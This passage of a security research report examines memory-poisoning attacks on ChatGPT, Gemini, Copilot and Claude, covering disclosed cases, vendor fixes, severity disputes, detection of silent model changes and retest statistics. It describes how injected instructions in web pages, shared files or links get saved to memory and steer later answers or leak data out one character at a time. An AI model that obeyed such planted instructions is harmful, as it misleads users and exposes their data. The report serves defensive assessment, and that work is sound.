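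OpenAI fixed the leak in September, in version 1.2024.247 of the app, so an attacker could no longer collect messages this way. Web pages could still write to memory, however, so an attacker could still bias ChatGPT's advice. In a comparison, the fix counts as exfiltration hardening but not as write gating.

Fixing the leak took OpenAI several rounds. Rehberger first reported leaks through images in April 2023. OpenAI added a check to the web version that December, but the iOS app remained vulnerable, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the same flaw. In July 2024 his attack text stopped working, and he had to find another version. Anyone who retried only the old text in August would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had fixed the leak.

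### Gemini in 2025

In December 2024, Rehberger reported to Google an attack on Gemini that used delayed tool invocation, and he published it on Embrace The Red in February 2025. He planted harmless falsehoods in Gemini's memory, including that he was 102 years old, then asked Gemini his age. The planted memory affected the answer, so the demonstration covered writing, retrieving and using a false memory.

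Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, Google said that the attack relied on phishing or similar trickery, that Gemini's memory had a limited effect on a session, and that the attack wouldn't scale.

The ticket left open whether the product team would fix the problem anyway. Rehberger promised to update his post if he heard of a change, but it lists none. Google may have fixed the flaw without telling him, so the right evidence grade for a fix is "unknown".

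### Two later ChatGPT cases

ChatGPT browses the web through a separate model that can't see the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how the security firm got the browsing model to pass hidden instructions on to ChatGPT, which then saved them to memory. An attacker could put such instructions in the comments under an ordinary blog post. Tenable sent OpenAI the details in December 2024 and asked for an update six times by mid-March. Its advisory still describes the flaw as unpatched, but OpenAI may have fixed it without Tenable recording the fix.

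The security company Radware reported a more elaborate attack in September 2025. By then OpenAI had added two restrictions. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, it couldn't use memory in the same chat, and it couldn't open an attacker's web address that came from memory. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the first restriction didn't stop ChatGPT from reading its memory first and using a connector afterwards. In the attack, a shared file planted a memory that told ChatGPT to open a certain email before each answer and follow the instructions in it. The attack then sent data out one character at a time through web addresses the attacker had prepared.

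Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days, which makes the evidence stronger than a demonstration that only the finder has seen. Radware reports a 100% success rate for one version, but not the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware doesn't say whether OpenAI blocked the memory write, the connector or the outgoing requests, so the case can't raise ChatGPT's score on any one criterion.

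The case suggests an extra test for write gating. A fixed rule can fail because its designers considered events in only one order, so the assessor should test memory and connectors in both orders.

### Copilot in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Rehberger found that a document could add memories to Microsoft 365 Copilot and delete existing ones. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he describes combining this with a separate leak so that Copilot would send out any password the user later mentioned. Microsoft paid him a bounty and told him it had fixed the memory flaw in December 2025 and the leak on 5 March 2026.

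Rehberger found similar memory flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. When he retried one attack a few weeks before presenting the work, Copilot consistently blocked the uploaded document, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce the attack either. He thinks Microsoft most likely added guardrails and filters on incoming content. If so, the fix stops known attacks, but differently worded ones might still succeed. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI expects some attack methods to remain.

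The security firm Varonis reported another flaw in the consumer version of Copilot in December 2025. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot could save an attacker's instructions while summarising a web page. The flaw was one of three in an attack chain, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. The United Nations University notes that the chain didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

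Rehberger had used an uploaded file against the consumer version, and Microsoft reported that route as fixed on 6 December. The fix may have missed web pages, or Microsoft may have closed the web route soon afterwards and needed until August only for the rest of the chain. In its advisory, Microsoft says that it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability and that nobody exploited it, but doesn't mention memory.

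### Claude in 2026

In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse an image containing a puzzle whose solution included invented facts about the user. Claude saved them to memory in 5 of 10 runs. Rehberger used a new paid account because his usual one was full of conversations about attacks.

This is one of the few case reports that give the number of attempts as well as successes. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 24% to 76%, and it applies only to this one image. In every run, Claude either suspected prompt injection or questioned whether it should store the facts, but it still saved them in half the runs. Claude's system prompt prohibited saving commands word for word, and Rehberger found instructions harder to plant than facts. Pulipaka and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the laboratory.

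Anthropic closed his ticket as a safety issue and suggested that he write to its model bug bounty address, but he got no reply from there. Anthropic has since replaced the memory system he tested, so his result is weak evidence about Claude's current memory.

Cisco attacked the memory files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a malicious software package that overwrote them during installation. The attack didn't require the model to save anything. In version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt, which reduces a poisoned memory's influence on the model but doesn't stop a package from changing the files. Claude Code users can check their version number to see whether they have this change, while users of Copilot and ChatGPT's web version can't because those run on the vendors' servers.

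### Promotional links in the wild

All these cases are demonstrations. The best evidence that outsiders try to poison memory in everyday use comes from Microsoft's February 2026 study of the pre-filled links behind some "Summarize with AI" buttons. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written to make an assistant remember a company favourably, usually as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, including one that sold security products. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website, which probably explains why so many unrelated companies used similar wording.

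Microsoft counted attempts, not successful writes. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't give a success rate for any vendor or say how many people received or clicked the links. The number of later answers affected would depend on the number of clicks and on how often assistants saved, retrieved and used the request. The study's headline figure of 50 prompts would be the same whether an assistant saved the request 1% or 80% of the time, but if 10,000 people clicked, the first rate would produce 100 poisoned memories and the second 8,000.

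Microsoft showed one successful write to memory, in which an assistant it doesn't name saved an invented website as a trusted source.

The count of 50 could easily be too low, because it covers only links in email, and most people would encounter these buttons on websites. Microsoft also reports that every prompt contained a phrase such as "remember" or "in future conversations", but this may be a result of how its researchers searched. The search queries Microsoft recommends to customers look for similar words, and if its researchers searched the same way, they would have missed prompts that used other wording.

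A company could use Microsoft's security software to list employees who clicked such links, and an administrator could then check those employees' memories for the brand. Dividing the number of saved entries by the number of clicks would give a rough write rate for that company's assistant, though it would miss memories that employees had already deleted.

### Disputes over severity

Vendors have given several reasons for treating memory poisoning as a minor problem, and researchers dispute most of them.

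| Vendor's reason | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|
| Google: the attacker has to trick the user into summarising a malicious document | Rehberger: the user only has to keep chatting, which is probably easy to arrange |
| Google: memory has a limited effect on a session | Rehberger: the effect on one person can still be serious, because false memories may influence later decisions |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: a false memory is a safety issue | Rehberger: in ChatGPT, a planted memory could leak every later conversation |
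| Anthropic, on Claude Code: users must vet the software they install | Cisco: installing a package is routine, and the poisoned memory then affects every project |

Google's point about likelihood is reasonable, because an attacker has to get a document in front of each victim. But the last step, the user's reply, seems to be a weak barrier, judging by Dash and colleagues' tests of attacks that waited for a routine "yes". Microsoft's study shows that companies can spread poisoning attempts widely through links, but this doesn't refute Google's view that Rehberger's attack wouldn't scale. His attack needed a document, and Gemini isn't on Microsoft's list of assistants that a link can open with a prompt.

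The argument over whether a problem is a safety issue or a security issue is partly about which team should handle it. It also affects the public record, because a ticket closed as a safety issue may never lead to a security advisory.

Severity scores depend on which effects the vendor counts. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each flaw from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the user has to act and how much the attack affects confidentiality (keeping data secret) and integrity (keeping data correct). Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record for Rehberger's case, gives a score of 5.3 and lists the effect on integrity as "none". A false memory is an integrity problem, so the record seems to cover only the leak. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, a "high" effect on integrity would have raised the score to 6.8.

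Microsoft gave Varonis's attack chain a severity score of 8.8 and rated its effect on integrity as high. This attack also required the user to act. Without that requirement, the formula would give 9.8, only one point higher.

News reports can make the scores even harder to compare. For SearchLeak, a different Copilot flaw that leaks data without using memory, The Next Web found a CVSS score of 6.5 in the official records, although Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gave the rating as "10/10 critical". An assessor should copy all the CVSS factors from the vendor's record, since the score alone doesn't show whether the vendor counted the memory write.

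### Why counting reports misleads

The product with the fewest known flaws isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose product A has ten flaws and researchers publish two of them, while product B has four and they publish three. B has the worse public record even though A has more than twice as many flaws.

Popular products attract more researchers. Radware opens its report by noting that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. The record also depends heavily on what a few people choose to study. Rehberger alone reported cases in all four vendors' products, and Varonis says its August flaw was the third it had found in Copilot this year. Cost matters too. Rehberger had to pay for subscriptions to test memory in Gemini and Claude, and outsiders probably test expensive enterprise plans less often.

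Vendors' reporting rules affect which findings lead to a fix or an advisory. In October 2025 Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of a Claude data leak as out of scope after an hour. Five days later it said such leaks were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup", according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025). OpenAI repeatedly sent Tenable to a bounty platform that Tenable said it couldn't use, until a staff member confirmed that Tenable already had the right address. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports that Microsoft closed four Copilot reports from another researcher because they didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. A researcher with less time than a security firm might have given up in any of these cases.

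Many cloud fixes never get a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Among the cases above, only the two Copilot reports have one. Microsoft says it published the number for Varonis's chain for transparency, even though customers didn't have to do anything. A comparison based only on CVE records would include Copilot's flaws and miss the others, which would penalise Microsoft for its openness. Searching those records for "memory" would miss the Copilot cases too, because Microsoft describes both as information disclosure.

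The totals also depend on what counts as one flaw. Rehberger's Copilot work involved five tickets, but he gives one CVE number for them. Varonis's chain of three flaws also has one CVE number, and Microsoft credits three finders for it, including a Microsoft employee. By contrast, Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven ChatGPT "vulnerabilities and attack techniques" in one post. Some reports repeat earlier work. Nassi, Cohen and Yair included memory poisoning in their survey of Gemini attacks for completeness and credited Rehberger. Other reports concern memory but not writing to it. Ayush Paul found a flaw that let an attacker extract what Claude remembered about a user (Willison, 2026), which belongs under exfiltration hardening.

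Any count of published flaws is also out of date when it appears. Varonis waited eight months for Microsoft's patch before publishing, so a comparison from July 2026 would have missed a flaw that Microsoft had known about since December 2025.

Incident databases can introduce errors. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards uses summaries written by AI. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) classes Rehberger's attack as a hazard because he had shown it only in controlled research. Radware's attack was also a demonstration, but OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data theft "had already occurred". Radware reports no theft from real users, so a count based on this database would include a real-world ChatGPT incident that Radware never described.

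## Keeping results valid when products change without notice

A write rate measured in March may no longer be accurate in October, because the vendor may have changed much of the underlying system while keeping the product's name. A silent server-side change is one the vendor makes on its own servers without announcing it or changing a version number users can see.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for such version numbers. Seven of the companies they studied offer both a chatbot and a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. None disclosed which dated version of its model was serving the chatbot, and only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its notes for developers. An assessor can therefore record the name of a product line, such as "GPT-6", but not the dated version tested.

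### What can change

| Part | How it could alter a memory-write result | Trace outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model refuses an attack the old one obeyed, or the reverse | A new name or a release note, or nothing if the name stays the same |
| System prompt | A new line about what to save raises or lowers inferred writes | Usually none, unless the tester archived an earlier prompt |
| Memory tool | Writes move to a background process, so a check straight after the chat misses them | A different memory page or different notices |
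| Retrieval rule | The write rate stays the same, but the marker turns up in more or fewer later chats | Recall of harmless facts changes too |
| Input classifier | The product removes the attack before the model reads it | Sometimes a warning or a gap in the summary, often nothing |
| Link handling | A pre-filled prompt waits for the user to press Enter, or never loads | The tester can see it in the message box |
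| Defaults | Memory starts switched off, or the model reasons for less time | The settings page of a new account, if the setting appears there |
| Staged rollout | Two accounts give different results on the same day | Differences between accounts, or "rolling out" in a release note |

Announced changes can also make results hard to compare, because users don't all get them at once. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 began reaching ChatGPT's main chat tab on 7 October. Paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go accounts got GPT-6 Luna a day later. Two testers reporting results for "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" that week could have tested different models. On 16 October, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro better tool use and several agents working in parallel, without changing its name.

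OpenAI has introduced memory changes in the same way. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) reported that in January, Plus and Pro subscribers received an improvement in how ChatGPT recalls past chats. The new version of dreaming started with Plus and Pro users in the US in June, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts over the following weeks. Any differences between American and European accounts that month might have been due to the rollout.

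Claude Code shows how confusing several small changes can be. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) dates the first to 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Fortune (2026) reports that some subscribers to other Claude products couldn't change that default, and that Anthropic disputed complaints about a lack of transparency. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to shorten answers, then removed it four days later because it hurt coding quality. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says its own tests didn't reproduce the problem at first. The model's weights and the API hadn't changed, so someone monitoring only the API would have missed the changes to Claude Code.

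The reasoning setting can also hide a change in the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked unaffected until the harmful share passed three-quarters, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as that share rose. Kaplan didn't test memory, but an assessor should still record the reasoning setting and, where the product allows it, test with reasoning on and off.

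### When an old attack stops working

Microsoft said in February that some reported Copilot behaviours "could no longer be reproduced", but the flaws may remain. A filter may now catch the known wording, a model update may happen to block the attack, or the retest may have used an account with different settings. The filter explanation is plausible because Microsoft lists blocking known prompt-injection patterns among Copilot's safeguards.

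A retest can separate these explanations if it varies the text, the account and the model:

| Explanation | Original text on several accounts | Reworded variants | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | Fails on all of them | All fail, by every route | Legitimate saves still work |
| Filter for the known wording | Fails on all of them | Many succeed | The product also blocks a harmless page that quotes the same phrases |
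| Model update | Fails with the new model | Mixed results | The attack still works if the tester selects the older model |
| Different account | Works on some and fails on others | Work on the same accounts as the original | The accounts differ in plan, country, settings or history |

The tester should run all these attempts within a few days on several accounts, including one with the original plan and settings, and ask a control account the same follow-up questions. The variants should keep the attacker's goal but share no distinctive phrases with the original, and some should put the text elsewhere in the document. If the original text fails all 20 times but 11 of 20 reworded variants succeed, the vendor has blocked one text and the product is still easy to poison.

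When an attack fails on retest, the original finding may also have been partly luck. If the attack worked only one time in five, four attempts in a row would fail 41% of the time even if the product had not changed. Interpreting the retest therefore requires the original success rate, which many vulnerability reports leave out.

An attack can stop working for more than one reason at once. A model update that makes the assistant resist every variant of the attack protects today's users as well as a fix would, but the next update could undo it. A fixed rule outside the model is more likely to last. If the tester can't select the older model, it may be impossible to tell which of these changes stopped the attack, and the right entry is "no longer works, cause unknown".

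### Detecting a change in a remote model

Early work on this problem asked a model the same questions again at a later date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. OpenAI had labelled the two versions separately, so the study showed how much a model could change under one product name but did not show how to detect an unlabelled change. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), the tester collects replies to the same prompts from two sources, or from one source on two dates, and uses a statistical test to check whether both sets could plausibly come from the same distribution.

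*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied that test to unofficial services that offer well-known models, and warned that a pass covers only the samples tested. The test also needs many replies, which makes daily monitoring expensive.

Two newer methods are far cheaper. The first, from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token and the model's log probabilities (its scores for the most likely tokens). These scores vary between requests, so the method compares averages. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 API endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests). Two of the companies replied when asked about earlier suspected changes, but neither would give details.

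Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return these scores. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed B3IT, which needs only the output. It relies on temperature, the setting *T* that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A token with score *zᵢ* has probability

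exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, a model always picks its most likely token unless two are tied. If two are tied, it sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. B3IT finds prompts that produce ties and checks each day whether both tokens still appear.

If each check sampled only one such prompt three times, an unchanged model would give the same answer all three times by chance in a quarter of checks (2 × 0.5³). The researchers therefore average over five prompts and count only changes that last at least four days. In 23 days they found eight such changes across 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice that the host had replaced the model.

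| Method | What it needs | Works on a chat product? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark questions | Answers to score | Yes, but slowly |
| Model equality testing | Many replies to the same prompts | Possibly, at high cost |
| Log probability tracking | The model's scores for each token | No |
| B3IT | Temperature at or near zero | No, unless the app lets the user set it |
| Repeated memory-write tests | Test accounts and markers | Yes |

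Even a perfect API monitor might miss a change in the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the apps and the APIs within seconds of each other. The apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average and were less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% through the APIs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 90.9% and 96.5%. A tester therefore needs more attempts in the app to be sure that a difference between two dates is real.

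Wang and colleagues have released a tool that automatically queries the chat websites and can monitor them over time. They turned memory off for their study, so someone testing memory writes would have to adapt the tool. They couldn't rule out that vendors were testing different versions on different accounts, and they warn that terms of service may restrict automated use.

Testing by hand avoids the automation problem but is slow. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT themselves. The same study also reports drift in the API. In August 2025, the model OpenAI offered as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in conversations with a simulated deluded user. By October, the model offered under that name showed roughly the reverse ratio. The August results came from SpiralBench,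 an earlier benchmark by one of the study's co-authors, so small differences in method may have contributed, but they are unlikely to explain a reversal of that size.

The API methods can all show that something changed, but not what changed, and a new model may have the same write rate as the old one. The best way to detect a change in how an assistant writes to memory is therefore to repeat the write test.

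### How many attempts a retest needs

Suppose an attack had a write rate of 60% in spring and the tester wants to know whether it has fallen to 20%. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of independent attempts needed on each date is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

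where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. Here that gives (1.36 + 0.53)² ÷ 0.16 ≈ 22.3, so the tester needs 23 attempts on each date. A version with a correction for small samples gives 28. Smaller changes take many more. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% requires 97 attempts on each date.

As in a single-date test, repeated runs of one wording don't count as independent attempts. If repeated runs of a memory attack have a correlation of roughly 0.8, like the data leaks in Rahman and Kim, then 20 wordings run three times each are equivalent to about 23 independent attempts (60 ÷ 2.6). Using the same 20 wordings on both dates should improve on this, because the tester can compare each wording's results across the two dates. Kaplan uses such paired comparisons and treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit.

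Kaplan's other precaution is a null test, in which the tester measures an unchanged model twice to see how much the results differ by chance. For a chat product, that means running the whole set twice on the same day. This matters for a simple drift statistic proposed in *RADE* (2026), the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

For memory, the outcome *g*(*x*) could be a silent save, a save with a notice, a request for confirmation or a refusal. *D* can reveal changes that an average hides, such as when the write rate stays at 60% but different attacks now succeed. But if every attack has a 60% chance of success each time, the results of two runs of an unchanged product will differ for 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of attacks on average. A *D* of 48% between March and October therefore suggests that the product changed only if two runs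 on the same day differ much less often.

A result of "no change" also needs a margin of error. If 14 of 23 attacks succeed on both dates, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 26 percentage points to a rise of the same size. The tester has ruled out a collapse in the write rate, but not a smaller fall that would still be a substantial improvement in security.

### A maintenance routine

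A comparison that people will consult for months needs upkeep, and the following routine would be manageable for a small team:

1. **Keep a fixed test set.** Run the same attacks, legitimate saves and follow-up questions each time, so that results from different dates are comparable.
2. **Hold some variants back.** Write a second set with the same goals in other words, and don't publish it. When a held-back variant becomes public or goes to a vendor, move it to the fixed set and write a replacement.
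3. **Do a small check often.** A few attacks and saves each week won't detect modest changes, but they can show that something large has happened and that a full retest is due.
4. **Archive the documents.** Save the help pages, release notes, settings pages and any published system prompt on each test date. Abraham and Bucknall recorded the address, access date and exact passage behind every score, and used the Internet Archive to recover pages from up to a year earlier.
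5. **Give every score an expiry date.** After that date the score stays on the page as history, but no longer counts in any ranking.
6. **Ask the vendor before publishing.** Send the results, the test dates and specific questions, such as whether the memory tool changed between them. Then print the answer, or say that none came.

The expiry date is partly a judgment, but the monitoring data give a starting point. Log probability tracking found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a chance of e^(−0.86 × 90/365), or about 81%, of going 90 days without one, and a 42% chance of going a year. Most of those endpoints served open models through hosting companies, and the 19 from OpenAI showed no changes. But a chat product also has a system prompt, a memory tool and filters that can change, so 90 days seems a reasonable maximum.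 A score should expire sooner if the vendor announces a new model or memory system, or if the weekly check gives a very different result.

A vendor that sees the attack text during the comment period could block it before publication. The tester should therefore run both the fixed set and the held-back variants again after the comment period. If only the fixed attacks have stopped working, the report should give the write rates for both.

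Companies that use these assistants can run a smaller version of the routine. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms building on a hosted model test each update and block it if it fails. A firm that buys ChatGPT or Copilot as a finished product usually can't refuse an update, but its administrator may be able to turn off memory until the product passes the tests again.

### Will vendors tune their products to the test?

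If a comparison becomes influential, vendors have a reason to do well on its published attacks whether or not their products become safer. Abraham and Bucknall raise the same concern about their own proposals for tracking updates. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but accept that neither would completely solve the problem. A vendor could also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues think a vendor that treated their monitoring queries differently would risk more damage to its reputation than an undisclosed update would cause.

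The held-back variants let a tester measure the problem. If the write rate is 5% on the public attacks and 50% on equally strong held-back ones, the vendor has probably tuned its defences to the public set, deliberately or not. The tester can check that the two sets are equally strong by running both on a product whose vendor has seen neither.

Some tuning also helps users. The companies behind the promotional links that Microsoft found used free tools and similar wording, so even a crude filter for known phrases would stop some real attempts. A vendor should get credit for the attacks such a filter stops, as long as the score comes from the private set.

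Keeping the whole test secret would make tuning harder, but nobody could check whether the attacks were fair or repeat the work. Publishing the method and the fixed set, and releasing private variants as they retire, lets readers check each result a few months late. Vendors can then block the published attacks, so the tester has to keep writing new ones for as long as the comparison is in use.

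## Why published comparisons disagree

A buyer who wants a ready-made ranking of assistants by memory security will find little. Only one published study, the website check by Pulipaka and colleagues, seems to have planted false memories in several vendors' live products. It made 25 attacks on each product. Leong, Xu and colleagues, and others compared several vendors' models, but ran them in shared software rather than in the vendors' own products. Atta and colleagues tested some products in 2025 but counted memory attacks and other attacks in a single total.

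Other sources name several vendors and are easy to mistake for comparisons of memory security. *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, Giri's personal demonstration page, labels seven assistants by how they handle a pre-filled link. *AI Memory Poisoning Defense Cheat Sheet*, a marketing page from the security vendor Reflectiz, says such links work in four assistants. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint and names four products without comparing them.

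| Source | What it covers | Date | Evidence | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models in rebuilt set-ups, four live products | Published May 2026 | Write, retrieval and use rates, plus selected attacks on live websites | Academic credit; funding from SPAR, a research programme |
| Jarin and colleagues | Five assistants on free accounts | June and July 2026 | What users could see, and what remained after deletion, with no attacker | Academic credit |
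| Search Engine World | Twelve consumer assistants | 10–11 June 2026 | Whether answers obeyed a hidden instruction | Trade site that wants readers |
| Microsoft | Links aimed at five assistants | February 2026 | A count of attempts, with no success rates | Sells Copilot and security software |
| Giri | Seven assistants | Undated, after February 2026 | Labels, with no number of attempts | Promotes Giri's security work |
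| Reflectiz | Four assistants | Undated, after February 2026 | No test results | Sells security products |
| TechRadar | Four products | 9 August 2026 | A security firm's account and earlier research | News site; Forcepoint sells security products |

Only the first row contains a write rate for memory poisoning.

### Three ways for ratings to diverge

Investors have a similar problem with sustainability ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

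The researchers split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope.** One agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement.** Both agencies count the same thing but measure it differently. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases.
- **Weight.** The agencies disagree about how much each thing matters.

To separate these, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weight each agency gave to each category. For any two agencies, the scope part comes from categories that only one of them covers. For the measurement part, the researchers applied a single set of weights to the shared categories, so any difference had to come from the scores. Whatever remains is the weight part:

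difference in ratings = scope part + measurement part + weight part.

On average across 15 pairs of rating agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The pairs varied a lot. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, while measurement accounted for 79% of that between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. For three pairs the weight figure was negative, meaning the different weights brought the two ratings slightly closer together.

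The split also depends on how broad the categories are. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. Similarly, for assistants, a test with poisoned documents and a test with pre-filled links differ in measurement if both belong to the category "write gating", but in scope if documents and links are separate categories.

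Nobody seems to have done this calculation for comparisons of assistant memory, and there are too few comparisons to attempt it, so the percentages don't apply to them. The contrast with credit ratings may be more useful. Berg and colleagues point out that creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and that financial reporting standards are mature. A write rate can be defined just as clearly if testers agree on the delivery route, the account settings and what counts as a stored memory. "Memory security" as a whole is more like sustainability, because people can reasonably disagree about what it includes.

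The study also found a halo effect. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores. An assessor impressed by Claude's open refusals might similarly score its audit logs too generously. Having different people score different criteria would reduce this risk.

### What divides the comparisons of assistants

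Many apparent contradictions arise because the tests differ in scope. Search Engine World tested whether assistants obeyed a hidden instruction in their answers, so an assistant could pass and still save a false memory. A TechRadar article about current products mentions an injection success rate above 95%, but that figure comes from an academic attack called MINJA on three older models, including GPT-4o-mini. MINJA also requires the attacker to type queries into the agent, which a stranger can't do in someone else's ChatGPT account.

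Comparisons with the same scope can still disagree because of how they measure security. Papers use the same abbreviations for different rates, and changing a model's set-up can reverse a ranking. The ranking can also depend on which result a reader quotes from a single study. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues calculated how often the whole attack worked for agent-action goals with three ways of retrieving memories. Each figure starts from 100 attempts and covers later tasks on a related subject.

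| Model | A second model picks memories | Search by meaning (estimate) | All memories in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 69.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 65.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 61.9% | 56.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 66.0% | 67.6% | 65.0% |

Kimi has the highest rate in the first column, and GPT-5.4 has the highest in the other two. Apart from Claude's, the rates are close enough that their order could easily be due to chance, but someone quoting only one column could present it as a ranking. The rates also rise if the attacker can try several texts and needs only one to get into memory. In the first column, Claude's rate would then be 8% and Gemini's 70%.

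The weight a reviewer gives each criterion can affect a comparison even when there is no scoring formula. Giri describes Claude's defence as strong and Duck.ai's as partial, although Duck.ai has no persistent memory to poison. Giri seems to give more weight to the warning Claude displays. Someone who cared only about lasting false memories would rank Duck.ai first.

Two comparisons of "Claude" may also disagree because they cover different plans, or were made on different dates and cover different memory systems. The ESG study largely avoided this problem because the agencies it compared were rating the same companies in the same year.

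Missing dates can make a disagreement impossible to resolve. Reflectiz says pre-filled links run in Gemini without confirmation, while Giri says Google removed the feature. Both may have been right at different times, or one may be wrong. Microsoft's February list of assistants that such links can open doesn't include Gemini, which fits Giri's account better.

Most of these sources also have something to gain. Microsoft sells one of the assistants on its list, along with software that looks for the links. Reflectiz uses its alarming description of the attack to promote a free download. Forcepoint proposes giving each memory a risk score, which is the kind of feature a security firm could sell. Giri's demonstration makes an assistant praise Giri's own research. Academics also benefit from reporting a high success rate, because it attracts attention.

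Having a stake in the results can influence what people choose to measure, but it doesn't make their claims false. Few outsiders could have searched as much email traffic as Microsoft did, and Microsoft's list includes its own product.

Press coverage can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* cites Microsoft as the source for the claim that "pretty much every major AI assistant is vulnerable", but Microsoft had counted attempts, not how many succeeded.

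### A warning from Claude and 24 false memories

Giri's page lists Claude as "Warns User". In the website check, selected attacks got a false memory into Claude in 24 of 25 cases. Both results could be accurate, even though they seem to conflict.

The attacks were delivered differently. Giri's uses a link that fills in the message box. According to the page, Claude displays the text without sending it and shows a banner warning that the prompt may be an attempt to manipulate the model. This happens before the model receives the message. Pulipaka and colleagues used documents, so there was no pre-filled link to trigger the banner.

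The choice of cases also matters. The 25 attacks on Claude had all succeeded in the laboratory, and they consisted of 19 behaviour goals and 6 agent-action goals. Claude's laboratory write rates for these were 64.2% and 6.5%, so an unselected sample with the same mix would have produced about

19 × 0.642 + 6 × 0.065 ≈ 12.6

successes in the laboratory, or half of the 25. Selection alone could therefore have roughly doubled the count.

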